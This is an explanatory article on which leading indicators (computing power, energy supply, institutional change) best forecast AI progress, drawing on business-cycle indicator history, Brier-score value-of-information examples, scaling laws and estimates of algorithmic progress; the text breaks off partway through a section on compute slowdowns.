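# Which variable to track for AI progress: computing power, energy supply or institutional change

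## What is being forecast, and what makes an indicator a leading one?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how that use will change work and public life. Forecasters rely on leading indicators, which are things they can measure now and expect to change before those outcomes do. Some count AI chips, while others track electricity supply or changes in how firms and governments operate. These indicators do not always move together, so a forecast can depend heavily on which one the forecaster chooses.

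A forecaster in December 2026 who wants to know whether AI will have changed employment in the United States by 2030 would naturally start with the official jobs report, but the one of 4 December is not much help. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions took another 78,000 off the September and October figures. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who found the report "awesomely strong" because he thought an economy this close to full employment had hardly anyone left to hire. Other analysts were alarmed. Rainey also reports that heavy investment in AI helped manufacturers add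 13,000 jobs.

Building the equipment for AI employs workers now, but the same investment could reduce employment in other occupations some years later if the finished systems do work that people currently do. A payroll count mixes the two effects and is available only after both have occurred, so forecasters look for earlier indicators. Sales of AI chips show how much computing equipment is on its way. Data-centre companies may sign contracts for electricity years before they switch anything on. Company reorganisations, in which managers redesign jobs around AI or stop filling certain posts, are much more directly connected to employment.

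Each of these is an indicator, a measurable quantity that people watch to learn about something else, called the target. Here the target is employment in 2030, but a usable target would also specify whether it covers all jobs or only office jobs, and what the figure is compared with. The lead time is the interval between a change in the indicator and the matching change in the target.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

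Economists have long classified indicators by their timing relative to the business cycle, the alternation of expansion and recession. A leading indicator tends to change direction before the economy does, a coincident indicator at the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards.

Building permits are a leading indicator because a builder needs one before hiring a crew or ordering bricks, so permits fall while crews are still busy on earlier projects. In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Economic Indicators*, the chart of housing starts, which are closely related to permits, peaks around mid-2005, well before the 2008 recession. Industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities, is a coincident indicator because it is part of the activity that shrinks in a recession. The average duration of unemployment is a lagging indicator. Someone who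 lost a job last week enters the average with a spell of one week, so a wave of layoffs takes months to push it up. The Chicago Fed's *Unemployment Duration and Labor Market Tightness* (1996) describes durations as trailing the unemployment rate by a few months, and that rate itself trails the economy.

Lead times vary considerably, even for indicators with decades of data. The Conference Board's July 2024 release, *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the U.S. Fell Slightly in June*, gives a typical lead of around seven months for its index, which combines permits with nine other series. But Steinberg reports in *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* that the version introduced in 1993 had led postwar recessions by anywhere from five to twenty months, so a forecaster could correctly predict a recession and still be more than a year off on its date. The index also fell sharply in 1984,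 and no recession followed. Such errors are one reason to test indicators before relying on them.

It also matters why an indicator leads. A permit leads because it is an early step in a physical process. Stock prices lead partly because they reflect what investors expect, and Steinberg adds that these expectations can fulfil themselves, because people who expect good times spend more. AI has indicators of both kinds, and some belong to both. An order for chips, for example, is a step towards a working data centre and also reflects the buyer's expectation that customers will come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts capital investment among the more robust signals for this reason, but warns that markets can produce bubbles.

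Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on what is being forecast. Unemployment duration is among the last things to improve after a recession, but it can help to forecast inflation. In an illustrative exercise, the Chicago Fed added duration to a simple statistical model, and the model's inflation forecast for 1996 rose from 2.0% to 2.5%. The proposed reason is that the long-term unemployed compete less for new jobs, and so hold wages down less.

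### The chain from electricity to employment

The order of events in AI follows from how companies build and sell it. Energy and chips provide computing capacity, which developers use to create models. People and firms then adopt the models for their capabilities, and adoption produces social and economic effects. Laws and company rules can speed up, slow down or block any of these steps.

| Step | What a forecaster can measure | Where laws and company rules act |
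|---|---|---|
| Energy and chips | Power contracts, chip sales | Approval of power plants and grid connections; export controls on advanced chips |
| Computing capacity | Operations per second of the installed chips | Building permits for data centres; a company's division of chips between research and customers |
| Models | Training compute | Copyright and data rules; legal thresholds based on training compute |
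| Capability | Benchmark scores | Safety tests before release; company policies on dangerous capabilities |
| Adoption | Users, revenue, reorganised jobs | Approval of medical or financial products; workplace policies on AI use |
| Effects | Jobs, wages, productivity | Employment law, unemployment insurance, retraining programmes |

Data centres are buildings full of networked computers, and the industry describes their size by the electrical power they draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power is the rate at which energy is used, so the power a site can draw limits how many chips it can run at once. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can run 500,000 of them.

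**Computing capacity.** The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Computing capacity is a rate, the FLOP per second that a stock of chips can perform. Training compute is a total, the FLOP that went into making one model. The everyday word "compute" covers both, and it is easy to slip between them; Sarma and colleagues themselves at one point gloss training compute as operations per second. The link between the two is simple multiplication:

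training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that, so the training compute is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company had instead used the same chips for experiments or to answer customers' questions, its computing capacity would have been the same but its training compute would have been zero. This is a problem for anyone who infers the size of the next model from chip sales. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing.

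Developers produce a model by training it. They begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model an enormous quantity of text, images or other data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After weeks or months, the model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

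Developers then refine the model, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Data and better methods matter here as well as computing power. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same capability with less training compute, can raise capability even when the number of chips stays the same.

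A model's capability depends partly on how much computing it uses during inference, which is the use of a model after training. Many recent systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing for those steps. So a model has no fixed level of capability that could be inferred from its training compute alone.

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a common way. A benchmark score is itself an indicator of real-world usefulness, and Bengio and colleagues caution that systems often do better on these tests than in practice.

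A capable model changes employment only once organisations use it, and some cannot do so immediately. Bengio and colleagues note that medical systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Firms also adopt slowly for reasons of their own. The lead time from a chip sale to a change in jobs is the sum of the delays at each step, so a forecaster who knows to the week when chips will be delivered may still be years off about when jobs will change.

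### Where the chain loops back

The chain has no clear starting point, because companies buy chips partly with revenue from customers or with money from investors who expect such revenue. Bengio and colleagues point out that if current investments fail to produce revenue, companies may cut their spending sharply, which would slow the growth of training compute.

In a second loop, AI systems contribute to AI research by writing code for training new models, helping to design hardware and generating data for their successors to learn from. Greater capability can therefore bring the next gain in capability sooner, without any prior change in chips or power. A forecaster who tracked only energy and chips would miss this effect. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

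Another feedback loop runs through politics, but it is slower and harder to measure. Lost jobs may lead voters to demand restrictions on AI, including on new data centres. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that a policy which neglects the labour market could erode political support for AI development.

### Three stages, three targets

People who argue about when advanced AI will arrive are often forecasting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include that capability, but before it has broad effects on society. The *onset of societal transformation* is when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

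Sarma and colleagues use the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting capability and the other its effects. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a similar gap. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the economic deployment that full automation would require. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since they also report that rewording a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

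Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the stage being forecast. Revenue from AI products lags capability, because a company has to build a system before selling it, and is roughly coincident with deployment. It may lead employment effects, if customers buy the software before they change their hiring, and it leads chip purchases when companies spend their earnings on more computing. A benchmark score is coincident with capability and leads the other two stages. Company reorganisations lag deployment in most cases and lead the employment statistics by perhaps a few quarters, though that interval is a guess.

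Some writers would add an initial stage that defines a threshold for AGI by training compute, hardware or energy. Sarma and colleagues keep such thresholds as a rough aid to policy but leave them out of the main scheme. Inputs can be easier to observe than capability, but a given input does not determine what a system can do, and a legal threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

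The same study rates how robust various signals are, meaning how consistent and independent they are, not how accurate. It rates trends in computing high, the continuation of scaling laws (the observed regularities between computing, data and model performance) medium, and forecasts of economic impact low. This order is a problem for someone forecasting jobs in December 2026, because jobs are at the far end of the chain, five steps from the best-measured quantities, and the quantities close to jobs will move late. If reorganisations precede job losses by six months, they will not be a good guide to 2030 until the middle of 2029.

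Whether that is soon enough depends on who needs the warning. Sarma and colleagues think labour policy can respond to displacement that has already appeared in the data, provided it unfolds over years. They add that the means of responding, such as retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance, take years of legislative and administrative work to build. A government that has not started that work needs an indicator from much earlier in the causal chain, even though it will be less certain.

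## How do forecasters test and choose an indicator?

Economists in the 1930s faced the same choice between early warnings and reliable ones, and they dealt with it by checking candidate indicators against the historical record. *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (Mitchell and Burns, 1938) examined 487 monthly and quarterly series for the United States. Mitchell and Burns were writing during a recession, and they could not tell from earlier recessions, which had lasted from 8 to 65 months, whether this one would last a few more months or several years.

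Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns had to date each recovery before they could test which statistical series turned ahead of it. They compared contemporary opinion in the trade and financial press with the available statistics, then chose the month around which the upturns in production, employment, prices and other activities clustered. They then counted how many months early or late each of 487 series had turned, and found that 71 were tolerably consistent.

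Mitchell and Burns's ideal indicator would cover at least half a century and lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months. It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction was meaningful, and its swings would be large enough to recognise. It would also be tied closely enough to general business activity to give some confidence that the past pattern would continue. No series met all these criteria. Every long series that usually led had sometimes lagged, and Mitchell and Burns thought it unsafe to rely on one series, or even a few.

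### Marks out of a hundred

Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, turned these requirements into a scoring system. They scored each series out of 100 on six criteria and took a weighted average. The table compares the scores for new orders for durable goods (long-lasting products such as machinery and cars) with the average for all 120 series with complete scores.

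| Criterion | Weight | Question | Durable goods orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | Does the series measure something with a known role in the business cycle, and how much of the economy does it cover? | 75 | 62 |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Do the figures come from direct reports and sound samples, with comparable methods over many years? | 72 | 66 |
| Conformity | 20% | Has it risen in expansions and fallen in recessions, without extra swings? | 88 | 72 |
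| Timing | 20% | Has it led, coincided or lagged consistently? | 84 | 48 |
| Promptness | 10% | How soon do new figures appear? | 80 | 61 |
| Smoothness | 10% | Does a change of direction usually mean a new phase of the cycle? | 60 | 62 |
| Final score | | | 78 | 62 |

Adjusted for their usual lead, orders rose in all nine expansions on record and fell in all nine contractions. If an unrelated series has a one-in-two chance of rising in any given expansion, its chance of rising in all nine is (1/2)^9, or about 0.002. Orders therefore earned full marks for this part of the conformity test. They lost some marks elsewhere because they also dipped in 1951, when no recession followed.

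Their timing was less impressive than their score of 84. Orders led the economy's peaks by a median of eight months, but the leads varied so much (a standard deviation of about ten months) that Moore and Shiskin scored them zero for regularity at peaks. Someone who saw orders fall had good reason to expect a recession but very little idea when it would start. Timing was the weakest criterion across the set, and nearly half the series scored below 50 on it.

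The scheme does not score an indicator higher for having a longer lead. A lead of thirty months might be too long for planning a response to a recession, and three months might be too short, but Moore and Shiskin saw no general reason to prefer one length to another because a forecaster can follow several series that turn one after another.

To see whether a series could score well by luck, they built an artificial one by adding up random monthly changes over 45 years, then scored it as if it had begun on each of four dates. It scored zero for conformity all four times, and for timing it scored zero three times and 26 once. So the historical tests are hard to pass by luck, at least when there are many recessions to test against.

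The other criteria involve more judgement. They gave every series either 75 or 50 for economic significance, depending on its breadth, because the finer schemes they tried did not work. They conceded that explicit scoring may only move the judgement to an earlier stage, where its effects are harder to see. Still, a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the scores.

### Combining series into one index

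Since no single series is reliable enough, economists combine several. The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* gives the procedure for the Leading Economic Index. The calculation starts from the monthly change in each component:

change = 200 × (this month − last month) ÷ (this month + last month)

This differs slightly from the usual percentage change. If a series goes from 100 to 110 and back, the usual formula gives +10% and then −9.1%, while this one gives +9.5% and −9.5%, which cancel out.

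Some series fluctuate far more than others and would dominate the index, so each component is weighted in inverse proportion to its volatility, the standard deviation of its monthly changes. Suppose an index had only two components, building permits with a volatility of 4% and factory working hours with a volatility of 0.5%. The inverses are 0.25 and 2, which give weights of 0.11 and 0.89 when scaled to sum to 1. A 4% fall in permits and a 0.5% fall in hours would then each lower the index by 0.44 percentage points.

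The statisticians sum the weighted changes to get the index's growth for the month. They add a constant so that the long-run trend matches that of the coincident index, then link the monthly growth rates into a continuous series and scale it to average 100 in 2016.

This formula weights components only by their volatility, not by how well they have predicted recessions, so judgement about what predicts a recession enters almost entirely through the choice of components. In 2012 the Conference Board replaced three of the ten, including the money supply, and expected better predictions because of how the new version performed on data since 1990, especially around the recession of 2008–2009. This is a weak test, because anyone who already knows when a recession came can find components that would have predicted it.

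According to a study by the economist Philip Klein in the Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, most of the earlier revisions reflected new and better data, or the end of an old series, rather than attempts to fit history more closely. A stronger check is to test the indicators on data that wasn't used to select them, as Klein and Moore did in *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting* with figures from the United States and nine other countries.

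### The false alarm of 2022 to 2024

The Leading Economic Index recently gave a long, false warning despite decades of testing. Its recession signal is based on the duration, depth and diffusion of a decline. According to the Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), the signal requires a six-month fall beyond a 4.4% threshold while the diffusion index, which measures how widespread the weakness is, is below 50. The Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* gives each component a score of 1 if it rises, 0.5 if it barely changes and 0 if it falls, then multiplies the average by 100.

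The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index signaled a recession from the summer of 2022 until the figures for January 2024, by which time it had fallen for 23 months in a row, CUInsight reported in *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*. No recession came, and the coincident index grew by 1.0% in the six months to January 2024. The Conference Board withdrew its forecast of a recession in 2024.

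The warning ended because the decline was no longer widespread enough, with six of the ten components now contributing positively. The index was still down 3.0% over the six months to January 2024. By the time of the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025), the rule expressed the six-month fall as an annual rate, and the threshold had moved to 4.1%. The January 2024 decline was about 6% at an annual rate, so under the later rule the index was still falling fast enough for a warning and failed only the breadth condition.

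Fisher Investments (2024), an investment firm, calls the signal false and suggests that the index needs more measures of services. This is one firm's opinion, but the index's components give it some support, since four of the ten concern manufacturing and none is specific to services. The emphasis on manufacturing had a reason in 1967. Services already employed more people than goods production, but Moore and Shiskin classed service employment as a narrow series because it did not represent the ups and downs of the business cycle. If Fisher is right, that reason no longer holds, and an indicator can become less useful because the economy changes, even when people still measure it correctly.

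### Which of these tests can AI indicators pass?

Economic significance is the easiest criterion to apply to AI. Developers need chips and electricity to train a model, and a law can prevent them from releasing it, so there is reason to expect all three variables to matter. The indicators vary in promptness. Listed companies publish their capital spending every quarter, but a forecaster may learn of a company's internal reorganisation long after it happens, if at all.

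Statistical adequacy is harder for AI indicators to achieve. Moore and Shiskin wanted totals compiled from direct reports by the people doing the activity. Sarma and colleagues note that the best data on AI research automation, such as internal records of code changes, belong to the AI companies. The available data also cover few years. The 1967 scheme gives two marks for every five years of data, up to 20. Durable goods orders received 18, and an AI series that began in 2016 would receive four.

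Capability scores would do poorly on smoothness. The best score on a benchmark stays flat until someone releases a better model, then jumps, and releases can cluster. Sarma and colleagues count four major releases from different companies within 25 days in late 2025. A forecaster would have seen a surge between October and December, but might have seen no change between September and October.

Nobody can yet apply the tests of conformity and timing properly, because there are too few independent episodes. AI has had "winters", periods when research slowed, but they came before most of the series that forecasters now follow began. The current boom is a single expansion. An unrelated series had one chance in 512 of passing the test that durable goods orders passed. It has at least one chance in two of having risen during one AI boom, and probably a much better one, because most economic series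 grow over time. Monthly data do not solve the problem, because 120 monthly observations of the same boom still cover only one episode.

For the same reason, correlation is weak evidence for an indicator. If two quantities each grow at a steady rate, their logarithms will have a correlation of almost exactly 1, even if neither affects the other. Training compute, data-centre electricity and the number of AI laws have all increased over the past decade. An unrelated quantity that rises steadily, such as a person's age, would correlate with the logarithm of training compute about as well as electricity does.

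Departures from the trend would be more informative than the trend itself. If chip deliveries slowed for six months while electricity supply kept growing, and progress in capability slowed a year later, that would be some evidence for tracking chips. Researchers who study recessions can find more episodes in other countries, but this approach is less promising for AI because developers in different countries use similar methods and often the same makes of chip.

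Forecasters are also hard to check. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened, and Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones.

### How much is a warning worth?

A forecaster without a track record to consult can still ask how much an indicator would change the forecast. In an invented example, a forecaster sees a 30% chance that American office employment will be at least 10% lower in 2030 than in 2026, and can follow one of two indicators, A or B. Each indicator either gives a warning by the end of 2027 or does not. A gives a warning in 80% of cases where the job losses are coming and in 20% of cases where they are not. For B, the figures are 60% and 40%.

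Of 1,000 possible futures that match the forecaster's beliefs, the jobs disappear in 300 and survive in 700. Indicator A gives a warning in 240 of the 300 and in 140 of the 700, so 240 of its 380 warnings are correct. A warning from A should therefore raise the probability that the jobs disappear from 30% to 240/380, or 63%. A gives no warning in the other 620 futures, and the jobs disappear in 60 of those, so no warning should lower the probability to 10%.

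B gives 180 correct warnings and 280 false ones. A warning raises the probability to 180/460, or 39%, and no warning lowers it to 120/540, or 22%, so neither result would change many plans.

The Brier score puts a number on the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who has no indicator and stays at 30% can expect a score of

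0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

For any probability p that matches the true odds, this works out at p × (1 − p). With A, the forecaster will be at 63% in 38% of futures and at 10% in the remaining 62%. The expected score, using unrounded probabilities, is

0.38 × 0.632 × 0.368 + 0.62 × 0.097 × 0.903 ≈ 0.143

So A improves the expected score by about 0.067. The same calculation for B gives an expected score of 0.203, an improvement of about 0.007. A's improvement is more than nine times as large, even though B is right more often than it is wrong.

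| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after a warning | 63% | 39% |
| Probability after silence | 10% | 22% |
| Expected Brier score (0.210 with no indicator) | 0.143 | 0.203 |
| Improvement | 0.067 | 0.007 |

The indicator with the best Brier score may not be the most useful one for a particular purpose. Indicator C, for example, gives a warning in 95% of cases where the losses are coming and in 50% of cases where they are not. It improves the score by only 0.039 because so many of its warnings are false. But when C gives no warning, the probability of the losses falls to 4%, compared with 10% for A, so a government that fears being caught unprepared might reasonably prefer C.

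The same arithmetic shows the danger of treating series that rise together as separate evidence. Suppose the forecaster adds another indicator with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as A. If its mistakes are independent of A's, warnings from both raise the probability to 87%. If it gives a warning whenever A does, the probability stays at 63%. Orders for chips and contracts for data-centre power may be close to the second case, since the same companies often sign both for the same project. Moore and Shiskin (1967) explain in *Introduction and Summary* that they left some high-scoring series off their final list because those series added too little to the ones already there.

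The 80% and the 20% are difficult to find. For recessions, an economist can estimate them by counting. For AI, somebody has to judge how often the warning would appear if the outcome were coming and how often if it were not, and two well-informed people may give very different answers. They should at least agree beforehand on what counts as a warning. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make people revise a forecast of slow progress: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

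### Choosing questions with conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this reasoning to choose questions for what it calls conditional trees. The builder of a tree starts with a distant outcome and looks for earlier events that would change people's minds about it. Each event becomes a fork with two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't. Forecasters estimate the probability of the event, then the probability of the distant outcome on each branch. Further events can divide the branches again.

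A good question needs a wide gap between the two branches and real doubt about which one the world will take. If q is the probability of the nearer event, the expected improvement in the Brier score is

q × (1 − q) × (probability on one branch − probability on the other)²

For indicator A this is 0.38 × 0.62 × (0.632 − 0.097)², which gives the same 0.067 as before. A dramatic event can make a poor indicator if it is unlikely to happen. For example, if an event would take the forecast from 30% to 90% but has only one chance in a thousand of happening, the expected improvement is less than 0.0004.

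This approach also suits decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a probability alone whether their own actions would change it. They recommend asking how a forecast would differ under particular investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. A tree can include such a choice as a fork.

### Robust signals and informative ones

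Sarma and colleagues take a less mathematical approach, in two tables. One contains their robustness ratings, which cover six commonly cited signals.

| Signal | Robustness | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing | High | Physical resources available for training | Computing is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Industry's belief in near-term progress | Markets can overinvest or underinvest |
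| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Direction of change across surveys, prediction markets and models | Definitions differ, and the participants are not a representative group |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Whether performance still improves predictably with computing and data | A change in methods or measurements could break the pattern |
| Predictions of specific dates | Low | Point estimates from various methods | No track record, and great sensitivity to assumptions |
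| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Projections of output and employment | No agreement across disciplines, and unclear speed of adoption |

These ratings do not measure accuracy. In the value-of-information example, suppose that training compute will almost certainly keep growing until 2028, so that a "warning" from it appears in 95% of futures where the office jobs disappear and in 90% of futures where they survive. Seeing the growth would move the forecast only from 30% to 31%, so compute would be worth less than indicator B even if everyone agreed on the measurement.

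The high rating for the movement of forecasts is also questionable. It relies on surveys, markets and models all shifting in the same direction, but Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If so, agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, just as the copy of indicator A added nothing to A.

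Their other table matches indicators to the disagreements on which they bear.

| Area | What to monitor | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Scores on tests that reward general reasoning over memorised material | Are current methods enough, or do they face fundamental limits? |
| AI research automation | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI performs; its contribution to new research directions | Could AI shorten later timelines by speeding up its own development? |
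| Economic usefulness | Productivity effects for workers of different skill; adoption beyond first trials; national productivity figures | How long is the gap between capability and economic change? |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs; whether capability still rises with computing | Do returns diminish at extreme scale? |
| Security-sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Have models moved from theoretical knowledge to practical operations? |

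This arrangement is closer to a conditional tree because it starts from what people disagree about. It also explains why some popular indicators do little to resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who think current methods will reach AGI and people who doubt it both expect benchmark scores to keep improving. Another year of improvement should therefore not change either group's mind, but success or failure on unfamiliar kinds of tasks might.

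National productivity figures have the same weakness in the argument about economic change. If they stay flat, one economist can conclude that AI spreads slowly, while another can point out that electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity because firms first had to reorganise around it. Flat figures are about equally likely under both views, at least for some years, so they are a poor guide to which is right.

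Neither table has a row for energy supply or laws, and change inside firms appears only as depth of adoption, under economic usefulness. Computing is therefore the only main candidate for a leading indicator of AI progress that has a robustness rating, and that rating doesn't measure how well computing predicts what AI systems can do.

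## How well does computing power predict what AI can do?

Forecasters' interest in computing power grew out of experiments with small language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and compared their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose over several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

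The curve is a power law, and a common form of it is

loss = floor + a × (training compute)^(−α)

Here a is a constant, and the floor is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as computing increases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured α of 0.093 for a modern model design, so each tenfold increase in training compute would remove about 19% of the remaining loss above the floor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger exponent, 0.154, though with different text and a different way of splitting it up.

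A forecaster cannot infer from a lower loss whether a model can debug a program. But for several years the most capable models tended to be those trained with the most compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, still described general-purpose models as becoming more capable through ever larger training runs.

### Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders can often estimate training compute without the developer's help. For a language model, the usual approximation is

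training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training text. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP.

Models trained with nearly the same compute can differ noticeably in performance. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most benchmarks. Kaplan's 2020 paper had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model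 size and training text in equal proportion.

If a company publishes neither a model's parameter count nor the amount of training data, forecasters have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time, and errors in those two figures multiply. A forecaster who assumes twice the actual number of chips and twice the actual training time will overestimate compute by a factor of four.

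### Separating compute from better methods

To connect compute with capability itself, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then used the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

with the natural logarithm. The coefficient k is the gain from more compute when methods stay the same. Everything else goes into b, so a rising b is algorithmic progress.

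The historical record makes k difficult to estimate, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capability rises by 0.55 units a year. A k of 0.37 with no algorithmic progress would fit this history as well as a k of 0.1 with b rising by 0.4 a year. But if compute stopped growing, progress would stop in the first case and continue at almost three quarters of the old pace in the second.

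Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute would add about 0.39 units, or roughly 70% of a recent year's progress at the frontier (the most capable models of the time).

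With k fixed, they calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the training compute developers needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

The range around that estimate runs from 1 to 50. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 gave yearly savings of about fivefold and fourfold, but LLaMA 3.1 gave about twentyfold, for reasons that Ho and colleagues could not explain. On these figures, if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year. The recent pace is 0.55, so the estimate is too wide to show whether progress would nearly stop or continue at almost its recent pace. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a narrower guess, that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress.

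This uncertainty matters little while compute stays on its trend, because anyone who underestimates k also overestimates algorithmic progress, and the two errors roughly cancel. Forecasters need to know k when compute leaves the trend, but the historical record is least helpful then.

Individual models can also be far from the trend. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, but Ho and colleagues score it at 2.09, slightly below the much smaller o1-mini at 2.16. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason through intermediate steps before answering.

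Reasoning models may also have sped up progress in a way that training compute doesn't reflect. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Outside estimates show training compute growing four- to fivefold a year with no similar acceleration, although there is little data on closed models after early 2025. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that the speed-up probably came from models using more compute during inference.

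A departure from trend like this can test an indicator, and training compute seems to have failed the test. But this is only one episode, and the detection method is unreliable. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time. In the real data, the change was 1.95 times, just short of their twofold threshold.

### What happens if compute slows?

Compute could have a larger effect than k measures, because researchers also need it to find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this effect on research in their model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every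 seven months between 2019 and 2025.

The model starts by multiplying training compute, C, by the efficiency of the available algorithms, A. The product is effective compute, and the horizon is a power of it. If γ is that power, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the yearly improvement in algorithm quality, A, is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, so algorithms become harder to improve as they get better. For A to grow steadily, E^λ and A^β must rise at the same rate, so A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's growth rate.

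If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. Ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Counting both routes, a 10% increase in all research compute would eventually lengthen the horizon by about 9%, with nearly half of that gain coming through experiments.

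The evidence for γ comes from 30 data points on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and about 95% after adjusting for how efficiently compute was divided between model size and training text.

Ho and colleagues also published a formula for converting capability scores into time horizons, which makes a rough check possible. The formula implies a γ of 0.62 with their average k, but 0.44 with the k from LLaMA 3.1 alone, so much of the agreement may come from using the same models.

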